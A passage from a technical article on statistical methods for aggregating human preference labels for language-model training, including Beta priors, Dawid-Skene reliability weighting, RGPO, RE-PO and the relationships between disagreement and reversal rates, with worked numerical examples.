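The independence assumption is that, for given like rates, a user who likes A is exactly as likely as other users to like B. This is doubtful because lenient annotators tend to like both responses and strict ones tend to like neither.

In the threshold model of Villemaud and colleagues, by contrast, anyone who likes just one response likes the one with the higher rate. With the same totals and the same uniform priors, the estimate rises from 0.652 to 184/225, or about 0.82. We can't tell from the totals which estimate is closer to the truth.

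Annotator identifiers make it possible to estimate the preference without assuming that likes are independent. If the same five users judged both responses, and four liked A while three liked B, then either two or all three of the users who liked B also liked A. Among users who liked exactly one response, A therefore leads either 2–1 or 1–0. With c = 1, the Beta estimate is 0.600 for 2–1 and 0.667 for 1–0.

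Treating likes as independent also gives a Bradley-Terry model, with the log-odds of a like as each response's score. These scores are $\log(5/2)$, or 0.92, for A and $\log(4/3)$, or 0.29, for B. The logistic function of their difference, 0.63, is 0.652. Using these scores further assumes that likes and direct comparisons separate the responses equally well. Goldberger and Rudi instead let the two differ in precision, and cite earlier evidence that, with this difference allowed, a single hidden utility per item fits human data well. If direct comparisons separated the loan responses twice as sharply, the difference would be 1.26 and the probability 0.78.

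Users who like both responses or neither are missing from all these figures. Under independence they make up 26/49 of the population, or 53%. Counting them as half a vote for each response gives

$$\frac12 + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

which is 0.571 at the posterior means. This formula doesn't need independence, because the share of users who like only A always exceeds the share who like only B by $a-b$. It does need users who like both or neither to be evenly split between the responses, which a like can't confirm.

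VPO treats Reddit scores as votes in a comparison. Treating likes the same way would turn four likes for one response and three for another into a 4–3 vote, with an estimated probability of 0.556 that the first is preferred. This ignores the users who saw a response and didn't like it. The error is small when both responses have equal audiences but can be serious when they don't. If four of five users like A and 40 of 100 like B, the estimated like rates are 0.71 and 0.40, but counting likes as votes gives an estimated probability of only 0.11 that A is preferred. Converting likes properly therefore requires the number of people who saw each response, which Reddit scores don't include.

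### Choosing the prior

A uniform prior looks neutral, but it makes a definite prediction about how often annotators agree. Two annotators agree on a comparison with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Averaged over a Beta(c, c) prior, this becomes

$$g = \frac{c+1}{2c+1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{1-g}{2g-1}$$

A developer can measure the agreement rate $g$ on comparisons with two or more labels and solve for c. Agreement of 75% gives c = 0.5, and agreement of 60% gives c = 2. The same values also predict how five votes should split across the dataset:

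| c | Two annotators agree | 5–0 either way | 4–1 either way | 3–2 either way | Estimate after 5–0 for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 49% | 27% | 23% | 0.917 |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.857 |
| 2 | 60% | 21% | 36% | 43% | 0.778 |

The agreement rate is also the posterior mean after one vote. If two annotators agree 75% of the time, a single label for A means a 75% chance that the next annotator will choose A too.

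A more general method is to pick the c that makes all the observed votes most probable. For a comparison with $n$ votes, the probability of $v_1$ votes for A is

$$P(v_1 \mid n, c) = \binom{n}{v_1}\frac{B(v_1+c,\; v_2+c)}{B(c,\,c)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function, the normalising constant of the Beta distribution. The developer multiplies these probabilities over all comparisons and looks for the c with the highest product. At least some comparisons need repeated labels. With one vote, the formula gives one half whatever c is, so a dataset of single labels contains no information about c. A sample of comparisons with repeated labels can provide it for the rest, provided that the sample resembles them.

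The fitted prior may still have the wrong shape. Suppose that in half of the comparisons one response contains a factual error that almost everyone notices, and in the other half the responses differ only in tone. The preference shares then cluster near 0, 1 and one half, and no Beta(c, c) distribution has three peaks. The developer can check for this by comparing the observed numbers of 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 votes with those expected under the fitted prior.

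Cho and colleagues chose c by its effect on training. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters at five values of c and used GPT-4-Turbo to compare its outputs with those of the model before preference training. The trained model won 49% of the comparisons with c = 0.3, 57% with 1, 53% with 10, 48% with 30 and 50% with 100. The eight-point gap between 0.3 and 1 is hard to explain by the prior, because that change only moves the target from 0.606 to 0.600 for a 14:9 score and from 0.64 to 0.60 for 2:1. Differences between training runs could account for much of the gap, so the result is weak evidence for c = 1.

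The prior matters more in other settings. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* reports a test of a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model, which has a prior on each item's strength. One parameter pulls these strengths closer together, and raising it from 5 to 100 increased the model's top-1 accuracy on one dataset from about 56% to about 72%.

Response-level labels allow a more basic mistake, which is to centre the prior on the wrong value, because no symmetry justifies one half for labels such as likes. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025), reviewers marked which astronomical images resembled a reference image, and they selected only 13.4% of the images they saw. With a flat prior, the estimated probability that a reviewer will call a pair similar is $(S+1)/(N+S+2)$, for $S$ votes in favour and $N$ against. For a pair with two votes against and none in favour,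 this gives 0.25, nearly twice the overall average. The paper's alternative prior, centred on 0.134, gives 0.05. The final model has a separate fitted centre for each image, between 0.024 and 0.216, so pairs with an unusual image need more evidence to count as similar.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) kept the flat prior for a similarly lopsided question. Three to six annotators judged whether each of 1,200 German TikTok comments was hostile to immigrants, and the majority said yes for 21.7% of the comments. When three annotators all call a comment harmless, $(k+1)/(N+2)$ gives a 0.20 probability of hostility, which is hardly below the overall rate. A prior with the same weight but centred on 21.7% would give 0.09.

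The flat prior also affected the classifiers' measured performance. The researchers used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Classifiers trained on human labels averaged 0.73 against majority labels, 0.61 against the Beta estimates, and 0.73 against estimates from a model that also learns each annotator's error rates. Much of the drop probably comes from the clearly harmless comments that the flat prior counts as one-fifth hostile. The comparison between training on human labels and training on the full set of GPT-5.2 labels came out the same way for all four classifiers, so the prior distorted the scores more than the ranking.

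A prior can also differ from item to item. In *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (2024), a model predicts how people will label each image, and its prediction serves as the prior for the actual responses. The predictions are Dirichlet distributions, which extend the Beta distribution to more than two options. With these priors, the estimates came close to the final distribution of labels after fewer responses than with a uniform prior, and the prediction's influence faded as responses accumulated.

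For preference data, a reward model that scores both responses could supply such a prior. Unlike Beta(c, c), this prior could change which response wins. If the model predicts that most people will prefer B, the longer loan response, and this is expressed as a Beta(1, 4) prior, a 3–2 vote for A gives an estimate of 0.4 and B wins. That may be a better prediction, but it no longer shows which response the annotators preferred. If the developer then trains a new reward model on such estimates, it will learn some of the old model's errors.

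### Votes as the prior in d-PM

*Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combined votes with a model's estimate based on the text a year before VPO. Its method, d-PM (preference modeling with disagreement), uses response-level labels, where annotators mark a single response as acceptable or unacceptable. It tries to infer from a few people's labels how everyone would judge the response. Wang and colleagues worry that one extreme label can dominate the average in such a small group.

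In VPO, the votes are the evidence that updates a fixed prior. In d-PM, the vote share is itself the prior, and the evidence comes from a neural network that reads the response. For response $i$, let $p_i(\rho)$ be the share of annotators who chose the verdict $\rho$, and $q_i(\rho)$ the network's current probability for that verdict. The training target is

$$r_i(\rho) \propto p_i(\rho)\,\frac{q_i(\rho)}{\sum_j q_j(\rho)}$$

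where the sum runs over the responses in the dataset. The fraction is large if the network considers the verdict more probable for this response than for most others. Suppose three of four experts find a response acceptable, the network gives it 0.6, and the network's average over all responses is 0.8. The weight for "acceptable" is 0.75 × 0.6/0.8, or 0.56, and the weight for "unacceptable" is 0.25 × 0.4/0.2, or 0.50. After normalising, the target is 0.53. It falls well below the vote share because the network rates this response lower than most. Training moves the network towards the target, which changes in turn as the network learns.

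Wang and colleagues say that the method accounts for the distribution of disagreement. However, it outputs a single probability that a response is acceptable, without the measure of uncertainty that the width of a Beta posterior provides. The formula also doesn't include the number of votes, so shares based on two annotators carry the same weight as shares based on four. Unless the developer smooths unanimous votes beforehand, a verdict that nobody chose has a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise.

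For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the network on about 17,000 replies to people seeking emotional support, each judged by two to four experts. They used the network's scores to rank ten candidate replies per conversation, and trained chatbots to give the higher-ranked replies more probability. They also trained three other versions, using majority labels, vote shares, or each annotation as a separate example. With the strongest of three chatbots, d-PM scored higher than all three alternatives on every automatic measure of similarity to the reference replies.

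The differences in human ratings were much smaller. Three annotators estimated, on a five-point scale, how many people each of 100 replies would help. The average was 2.69 for the original chatbot, 2.75 with vote shares, 2.76 with majority labels and 2.78 with d-PM. The experiment doesn't isolate the Bayesian step, because only the version with vote shares used squared error as its loss.

Wang and colleagues' second experiment used moral rules of thumb. Instead of several votes, each rule had a single annotator's estimate of the proportion of people worldwide who would agree with it. The method used this estimate as the vote share, although it reflects only one person's view of what others think. Human raters again expected slightly wider agreement with the rules from the d-PM version, scoring them 2.56, compared with 2.50 for those from the version trained directly on the estimates.

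Wang and colleagues also question whether a response's score should equal the proportion of people who accept it. They think a sentence that only 20% of people find helpful should perhaps score close to 0. They avoided the issue by using only the ranking of the candidates, which is the same under any scoring that gives higher proportions higher scores.

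## Weighting annotators by reliability

The Beta estimate counts every vote equally. But if some annotators are more accurate than others, the output with fewer votes can be more likely to be the better one. Suppose one of the loan responses really is better, and before anyone votes, A and B are equally likely to be that one. Three annotators judge the pair. The first picks the better response 90% of the time and chooses A. The other two are each right only 60% of the time, and both choose B.

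The first annotator's vote is nine times as probable if A is better (0.9) as if B is (0.1). Each of the other votes is two thirds as probable if A is better (0.4) as if B is (0.6). If the annotators make their mistakes independently, these ratios multiply, and the odds that A is better are

$$9 \times \frac23 \times \frac23 = 4$$

This gives a probability of 0.8 to the response that lost the vote 2–1.

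A vote from an annotator with accuracy $r$ adds $\log\frac{r}{1-r}$ to the log-odds of the chosen response. This weight is 2.20 for an accuracy of 0.9, 0.41 for 0.6 and zero for someone who guesses at random, so it takes six annotators with accuracy 0.6 to outvote one with 0.9. Using the accuracies as weights would be a mistake, because two annotators with accuracy 0.6 would then outvote one with 0.9, by 1.2 to 0.9. An annotator with accuracy below 0.5 has a negative weight, so their vote for one response is evidence for the other.

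In practice, developers don't know the annotators' accuracies or the correct winners needed to calculate them, so they have to estimate both from the labels. An annotator's estimated accuracy is usually called their reliability.

### The Dawid-Skene model

The classic method for weighting annotators by reliability is the Dawid-Skene model (1979). *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to preference labels as the first step of Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). The adapted model allows three outcomes for each comparison: A is better, B is better, or a tie.

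In the model, each comparison $i$ has an unobserved true outcome $T_i$. Each annotator $j$ has a confusion matrix, whose entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that the annotator answers $k$ when the true outcome is $t$. The matrix can represent habits that a single accuracy value would hide, such as a reluctance to pick a winner. The model also includes the overall share $\pi_t$ of comparisons with true outcome $t$.

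The method estimates these quantities by expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps. The expectation step takes the current confusion matrices as given and computes the posterior probability of each outcome for each comparison:

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_{j} C^{(j)}_{t,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_{j} C^{(j)}_{t',y_{ij}}}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s answer and the products run over the annotators who judged comparison $i$.

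In the sample record for the loan responses, annotators 01 and 02 answered A, 04 answered B, and 03 and 05 marked a tie. Suppose the current estimates describe 01, 02 and 04 as decisive annotators who rarely mark ties, and 03 and 05 as cautious ones who often do:

| True outcome | Decisive annotator answers A / tie / B | Cautious annotator answers A / tie / B |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.7 / 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 |
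| Tie | 0.4 / 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 0.6 / 0.2 |
| B is better | 0.2 / 0.1 / 0.7 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.6 |

If 40% of all comparisons favour A, 20% are ties and 40% favour B, the three numerators, with the annotators in order from 01 to 05, are

- A is better: 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0035
- tie: 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.0046
- B is better: 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.0010

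Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.39, 0.50 and 0.11. A tie is the most probable outcome, although A has twice as many votes as B. If we rule out a tie, the probability that A is better is 0.78.

The maximization step then updates the confusion matrices, using these probabilities as fractional counts:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk} \leftarrow \frac{\sum_{i} \gamma_{it}\,\mathbb{1}(y_{ij}=k)}{\sum_{i} \gamma_{it}}$$

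where the sums run over the comparisons that annotator $j$ judged, and $\mathbb{1}(y_{ij}=k)$ is 1 if the annotator answered $k$ and 0 otherwise. For annotator 01, the loan responses count as 0.39 of a comparison with true outcome A, 0.50 of a tie and 0.11 of a comparison with true outcome B, all answered with A. If the counts for true outcome A add up to 90 over the whole dataset, and 63 of them come from comparisons where annotator 01 answered A, the new entry is 63/90, or 0.7. The new $\pi_t$ is the average of $\gamma_{it}$ over all comparisons.

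The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. No round lowers the likelihood of the observed labels, but the procedure can stop at a local optimum, so the starting point matters. Vote shares are a natural starting point. Annotators who usually agree with the others then gain weight in the first round, which moves the estimated outcomes closer to their answers.

### Reliability scores in RGPO

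Huang and colleagues applied the model to the helpfulness labels of MultiPref, which has 227 annotators, and to a version of HelpSteer2 that keeps the individual annotations. Counting votes equally produced ties in 12% of comparisons in each dataset, whereas the model predicted ties for 29% of comparisons in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2. RGPO drops the predicted ties before training and gives contested comparisons less weight. The researchers interpret the increase in ties as a sign that counting votes equally forces a winner on ambiguous comparisons. This is plausible, but nobody knows the true outcomes, so the increase doesn't show that the model identifies ties correctly.

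An annotator's reliability score is the average of the three diagonal entries of their confusion matrix, which are the probabilities of answering correctly for each true outcome. The average score on MultiPref was 0.646. This is not directly comparable to an accuracy of 0.9, because someone who picks the right winner whenever there is one but never marks a tie scores only two thirds. Answering at random scores one third. A low score can therefore reflect how an annotator uses ties rather than carelessness. Some annotators scored below 0.4, mostly because they had labeled too few comparisons for a stable estimate.

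Huang and colleagues also say that the scores account for difficulty, so annotators who were given ambiguous comparisons aren't unfairly penalized. I expect this protection to be only partial. Apart from the tie category, the model has no term for difficulty, and it uses the same confusion matrix for all of an annotator's comparisons, however close the two responses are.

HelpSteer2 lacks annotator identifiers, so Huang and colleagues treated the first annotation of every comparison as coming from one annotator, the second as coming from another, and so on up to six. These six assumed annotators had scores between 0.479 and 0.699 and differed in how generously they rated. But if many people's annotations appear in the same position, the score for that position is an average over all of them and doesn't measure any one person's reliability.

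The RGPO paper first defines +1 as a preference for response B, but later treats A as the winner when the estimated outcome is +1. The estimation works with either convention, but a reimplementation that mixes them would swap the winner and the loser in every training pair.

### Reliability from agreement

It may seem odd that one can measure accuracy without knowing a single correct answer. The information comes from how often annotators agree. Write +1 for a vote for A and −1 for a vote for B, and suppose that two annotators with accuracies $r_1$ and $r_2$ are equally accurate whichever output is better. If their errors are independent, the product of their votes averages

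$$(2r_1-1)(2r_2-1)$$

which equals twice their agreement rate minus 1. Now take three annotators. The first and second agree on 74% of comparisons, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only the first annotator:

$$(2r_1-1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

so $r_1$ is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two.

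However, the square has a second root, which gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. These would produce the same agreement rates as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but with every winner reversed. The labels can't rule this out, so the method also has to assume that most annotators are right more often than wrong.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) uses agreement in this way to train simulated robots from the preferences of a crowd. It computes the covariance between every pair of users' votes and weights each user by their entry in the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix. If errors are independent, these weights are roughly proportional to $2r-1$. For accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, the ratio of the weights is 4 to 1, compared with 5.4 to 1 for the log-odds. The calculation takes a few lines of code and has no settings to tune.

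In their main test of the labels, Chhan and colleagues simulated 100 crowds of each size (7, 11 and 15 users), with most users having error rates between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote made fewer errors than the majority vote in about 90% of the crowds. The difference was usually below four percentage points, and it was larger when users varied more in accuracy. The researchers then trained robots on labels from two simulated crowds of 15. Weighted labels produced better robots on all three tasks for the crowd where they expected a gain of about four points, but made little difference for the crowd where they expected almost no gain.

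The method also requires every user to judge every comparison, which rarely happens in real preference datasets. In MultiPref, each annotator labeled about 184 comparisons on average, but any two annotators had only two or three in common, too few to give a useful agreement rate. Dawid-Skene handles sparse overlap better because it compares each annotator's answers with those of everyone else who judged the same comparisons, but it still needs some overlap. Two annotators aren't enough for the calculation above, since a product of 0.48 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 as well as 0.98 and 0.75. Agreement can't be measured at all when each comparison has only one label.

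### Evidence from other comparisons

If the same outputs or systems appear in many comparisons, annotators don't need to judge the same pairs. Someone who often prefers a system that loses nearly all its other comparisons is probably careless. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* builds this idea into a Bradley-Terry model called BBQ. Each annotator has a quality $q$ between 0 and 1, and the probability of choosing A is

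$$q\,\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) + \frac{1-q}{2}$$

The annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability $q$ and otherwise guesses. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, which corresponds to $q = 0.9$ for everyone. BBQ instead estimates $q$ for each annotator, again with EM.

The expectation step computes the probability that a vote was a real judgment rather than a guess. If an annotator has a quality of 0.5 and votes for an output that the scores favour with probability 0.9, this probability is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25), or 0.64. If the annotator votes for the other output, it is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25), or 0.17. The second vote therefore counts for much less in the updated scores and lowers the annotator's estimated quality.

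The clearest test used human comparisons of 28 image-compression systems. The researchers drew 10,000 random resamples of the annotators and checked how often each method's top system matched the one on the official leaderboard of a 2024 compression challenge. With annotators who had passed checks of their eyesight and screens, BBQ matched the leaderboard in 99.9% of resamples, and a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model without annotator quality matched it in 98.9%. With unscreened annotators, BBQ matched it in 61%, Crowd-BT, an earlier model with annotator quality, in 32%, and the Bradley-Terry model in 24%.

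The improvement was mostly in identifying first place. With unscreened annotators, the rank correlation with the whole leaderboard was 0.843 for BBQ and 0.837 for the model without annotator quality. BBQ also had no clear advantage with few annotators or few comparisons per annotator. The researchers disclose that two of them worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of evaluation and paid for the study.

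By contrast, a typical preference dataset for training language models may contain thousands of prompts, each with two responses that appear in only one comparison. Scores fitted separately to each response then can't carry evidence from one comparison to another, but a model that takes the text as input can, because it treats similar responses alike.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the language model in training for this purpose. RE-PO, short for Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization, needs annotator identifiers if it is to learn individual reliabilities, but it doesn't need repeated labels. Suppose an annotator with reliability $\eta$ chooses A, and the model currently gives A a probability $p$ of being the better response. The probability that the label is correct is

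$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

For $\eta = 0.8$, $w$ is 0.63 when $p = 0.3$ and 0.31 when $p = 0.1$. In the second case, a label for A becomes a training target that favours B. The model trains on $w$ as a probabilistic label, and the annotator's reliability moves towards the average $w$ of their labels in the current batch.

The data in the main experiments had no annotator identifiers, so Cao and colleagues treated all labels as coming from one annotator. With a single reliability for the whole dataset, RE-PO can discount labels that conflict with the model, but it can't give careful annotators more weight. They evaluated the trained models with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares each model's answers with reference answers. RE-PO raised DPO's length-corrected win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% for a Mistral model and from 40.8% to 44.1% for a Llama model.

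The Mistral gain depends on the initial reliability and how fast it is updated. Cao and colleagues tried several values of each, and the reported 35.5% win rate comes from the best combination. With other values the win rate was between 30.1% and 33.4%, still above DPO but by less.

A further experiment, more relevant to weighting annotators, used MultiPref and estimated a separate reliability for each of the 227 annotators. Compared with ordinary DPO, the win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. The experiment did not include a run of RE-PO with one shared reliability, which would have shown how much of the gain came from telling annotators apart.

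Cao and colleagues also prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true values if the model's probabilities are already exactly right and not all one half. In a test with artificial noise, the estimates stayed close to the true reliabilities. Real training starts from a model that is neither perfect nor neutral, and the researchers acknowledge that a badly misaligned model could give high confidence to wrong labels. For example, if the model favours long answers, an annotator who prefers the short loan response will look unreliable, and the model will learn less from the labels that could correct it.

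### When annotators share a bias

All these methods multiply the evidence from different annotators, which is only valid if their errors are independent given the correct winner. Suppose five annotators with a reliability of 0.8 all choose B. The combined odds that B is better are 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If all five just pick the longer response, four of the votes add no evidence, and the odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

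Shared errors also distort the estimated reliabilities. Suppose three annotators each have a true accuracy of 0.7, but the second and third share a preference for long responses and agree with each other 90% of the time. The first errs independently and agrees with each of them 58% of the time. The agreement calculation then estimates a reliability of 0.95 for each of the two who share a bias and 0.59 for the first. With three annotators and plenty of data, a Dawid-Skene model with the same symmetry between A and B gives the same estimates, because these reliabilities reproduce the agreement rates exactly.

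If the second and third annotators choose B and the first chooses A, the estimated probability that B is better is 99.6%. The correct value is much lower. The two biased annotators are both right in 65% of comparisons and both wrong in 25%, so the odds for B are

$$\frac{0.65}{0.25} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} = 1.11$$

a probability of 53%. A majority vote would also have chosen B, but nobody would have read a 2–1 vote as near certainty.

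Varying difficulty has a similar effect even if nobody is biased. Suppose half the comparisons are easy and half are hard, and every annotator is right 90% of the time on the easy ones and 50% of the time on the hard ones. Their average accuracy is 70%. But because they agree often on the easy comparisons, their overall agreement is 66%, and the calculation gives a reliability of 78%. The estimated probabilities will then be too extreme on the hard comparisons, where the votes are no better than chance.

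### When a minority disagrees consistently

The methods so far also assume that each comparison has one correct outcome. If annotators want different things, the fitted outcome tends to follow the larger group, and the smaller group looks inaccurate. Huang and colleagues say that their latent preference isn't meant to impose a single objectively correct answer, but the confusion matrices still treat every label that differs from it as an error.

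Suppose that A wins the loan comparison 3–2. The three annotators who chose A like clear recommendations, and the two who chose B like to decide for themselves. Across the dataset, most comparisons involve other qualities, such as accuracy, on which everyone agrees. The fitted model might then give the three annotators a reliability of 0.9 and the other two 0.7. The odds for A are

$$9^3 \times \left(\frac{3}{7}\right)^2 \approx 134$$

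and the probability is 99.3%, although 40% of this small group prefers B.

If every comparison divides the two groups, the minority's reliability could fall to 0.1, and its two votes for B would count as strong evidence for A. RE-PO can likewise turn such votes into targets for the opposite response. BBQ's lowest quality is zero, so it can remove a vote's influence but can't reverse it. Either way, the result leaves out the minority's preferences. A developer therefore can't tell from a low reliability score whether an annotator was careless or had a different but genuine preference.

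### Gold questions

If annotators' accuracies are unknown, they can be estimated by including some comparisons with known answers, called gold questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these questions need near-certain answers and must look like the rest of the task. They propose choosing the comparisons a reward model is most confident about and having experts check them. On most of six preference datasets, the reward model they tested agreed with more than 90% of the human labels in the tenth of comparisons it was most confident about.

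They tested their realistic gold questions against explicit instructions such as "Please select the first option", using 90 annotators from the recruitment platform Prolific. For each type of check, they compared how accurate annotators were on the other comparisons if they answered every check correctly and if they made at least one mistake. The gap in accuracy was larger with the gold questions. An obvious instruction tests whether an annotator noticed it, which is a weaker test than judging two responses.

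The number of questions also matters. Someone who clicks at random gets at least eight of ten right about 5% of the time, and repeated questions are easy to recognise and share. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens of questions or up to a hundred. But annotators who know that a bonus depends on a pass mark may adjust their effort to just reach it. The researchers prove that the variance of the result then shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ for $n$ questions, even under the best contract. If effort were fixed, more questions would quickly remove the uncertainty about who passes.

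Gold questions also need clear answers, so a high score shows that an annotator pays attention, but not how well they judge close comparisons between good responses. Gold questions can reveal a shared bias if some have a correct answer that goes against it, such as a short response that is better than a long one. In the example with three annotators, enough representative gold questions would correct the reliabilities from 0.59 and 0.95 to 0.7 for everyone. But the model would still count the two biased votes as independent and give B a probability of 70% rather than 53%.

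Users who judge responses to their own prompts can't be checked with gold questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two responses with models of different quality. Attentive users should then favour the better model, while careless ones choose each about equally often. In their simulation, 400 users each gave 50 labels, and a reward model supplied the attentive choices. When the better model won 74% of attentive comparisons, removing the users who seemed least attentive raised the trained model's win rate from 60% to 64%. When both responses came from the same model, removing users left the win rate at 59%. A real user who prefers the weaker model's style would also look inattentive.

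### Priors on reliability

A Beta prior works for reliability just as it does for preference shares. Suppose most annotators are right about 80% of the time, and a newcomer has agreed with the known winner in one of three comparisons. A Beta(8, 2) prior raises the newcomer's estimated reliability from 0.33 to 0.69. After 300 comparisons with the same agreement rate, the estimate would be 0.35.

Sometimes the prior has to do more than smooth the estimates, because labels alone can't determine how attentive a user is. Cai and Li give the example of a user who chooses the better model's response 60% of the time. The user may always pay attention, with the better model winning 60% of careful comparisons. Or the better model may win every careful comparison, and the user pays attention only 20% of the time and otherwise guesses, which gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. More labels of the same kind can't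 separate these explanations. Cai and Li suggest either ruling out the second by assuming that the better model wins at most 70% of careful comparisons, or measuring its win rate on a few tens of expert labels. The assumption makes the user's estimated attentiveness depend directly on a number the developer chose.

### Separate models for groups

A developer who expects real differences of opinion can estimate more than one set of preferences. Chhan and colleagues simulated 15 users who judged a hopping robot, 11 by its speed and four by the height of its jumps. Early in training, the weights from the eigenvector separated the two groups, with a boundary close to zero. In a larger simulation with groups of 110 and 40 users, automatic clustering of the weights found two groups. Aggregating each group's votes separately produced label errors of about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority.

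After more training, the fast robots also jumped high. The two groups then voted alike, and the clustering found only one group, although the annotators' goals hadn't changed. So annotators can appear to share a preference because the comparisons never offered a choice between the things they value. To find out whether some users want a recommendation and others want to decide for themselves, a developer has to include pairs like the loan responses.

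*Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2019) describes a model that gives each item a consensus score and adds a personal deviation for each annotator. The model builds these deviations from a limited number of shared patterns of taste rather than assigning annotators to fixed groups, so two people can have similar tastes in one area and different tastes in another. When an annotator has given few labels, the model can learn about their preferences from others who answered similarly.

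They tested it on judgments by 1,442 crowd workers about which of two arguments was more convincing. For arguments on topics and positions left out of training, it predicted the consensus winner with 79% accuracy. A model that ignored who had answered reached 77%. A third method, which used Crowd-BT to estimate each worker's accuracy and treated all disagreement as error, reached 75%, so weighting by reliability did worse than not weighting on this subjective question. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of weighting, because the third method also scored the arguments first and only then learned to predict the scores from the text.

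Personal models need enough labels from each person, or at least from people with similar tastes. They also give the developer several answers, while a training pipeline usually takes one. In the loan example, a group model could show that one group prefers A and the other prefers B. The developer would then have to decide whether to train separate models, combine the groups in proportion to their size, or let users choose the kind of answer they want.

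## Measuring how often single labels disagree with aggregates

A developer with one label per comparison may want to know how many recorded winners would change if several people had judged each pair. Published agreement figures measure at least three different things, so a given figure may not be the one the developer needs.

The disagreement rate is how often two annotators choose different outputs in the same comparison. The reversal rate is how often a single label favors a different output than the aggregate does. The conflict rate is how often two aggregates favor different outputs, for example when most experts prefer output A and most crowdworkers prefer output B.

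### How the rates are related

Suppose we draw annotators independently from one population in which a share $p$ prefers A, and each must choose A or B. Two annotators disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. A single label contradicts the population's majority with probability $\min(p, 1-p)$, the share of people in the minority. With $p = 0.7$, two annotators disagree 42% of the time, and a single label contradicts the majority 30% of the time.

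The conflict rate also depends on the size of the aggregates. If two independent aggregates each match the minority's choice with probability $q$, they conflict with probability $2q(1-q)$. For two majorities of five at $p = 0.7$, $q$ is 0.163 and the conflict rate is 27%. The conflict rate approaches zero as the aggregates grow, as long as both come from the same population. The reversal rate stays near 30% however large the aggregate is, because the single label is still one person's choice.

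Most studies report the disagreement rate averaged over many comparisons, which limits the average reversal rate but doesn't determine it. On one comparison, the reversal rate is $m=\min(p,1-p)$ and the disagreement rate is $2m(1-m)$. Since $m$ is at most one half, $2(1-m)$ is at least 1, so $m$ can't exceed $2m(1-m)$. The average reversal rate is therefore never higher than the average disagreement rate.

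For the lower bound, let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over all comparisons and $D$ the average disagreement rate. The average of $m^2$ is at least $\bar m^2$, so

$$D = 2\bar m - 2\,\overline{m^2} \le 2\bar m(1-\bar m), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \bar m \ge \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2D}}{2}$$

If annotators disagree on 40% of comparisons, the reversal rate is between 27.6% and 40%. The minimum occurs when every comparison splits the population 72 to 28, and the maximum when four fifths of the comparisons split people evenly and the rest are unanimous. A Beta(2, 2) distribution of preference shares, which also produces 40% disagreement, gives a reversal rate of 31%.

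Reversals matter more in the 72-to-28 case, where each one goes against a clear majority.

### Keeping the tested label out of the aggregate

Nobody observes the true majority, so researchers compare a label with the majority of the collected votes. A label that is one of those votes is more likely to agree with their majority than a label collected separately, because it helped determine the result.

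Suppose five annotators judge a pair with $p = 0.7$. A label picked at random from the five contradicts their majority with a probability equal to the minority's vote share, which is 0.4 after a 3–2 vote, 0.2 after 4–1 and zero after 5–0. Averaged over all possible votes, this is 25.4%. A sixth annotator, whose label isn't part of the aggregate, contradicts the majority of five with probability

$$0.7 \times 0.163 + 0.3 \times 0.837 = 0.365$$

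or 36.5%. The true reversal rate of 30% lies between the two:

| Preference share for A | Two annotators disagree | Label against true majority | Label against majority of five that includes it | Label against majority of five others | Two majorities of five conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 49.5% | 45.0% | 30.9% | 49.1% | 48.3% |
| 0.70 | 42.0% | 30.0% | 25.4% | 36.5% | 27.3% |
| 0.90 | 18.0% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 10.7% | 1.7% |

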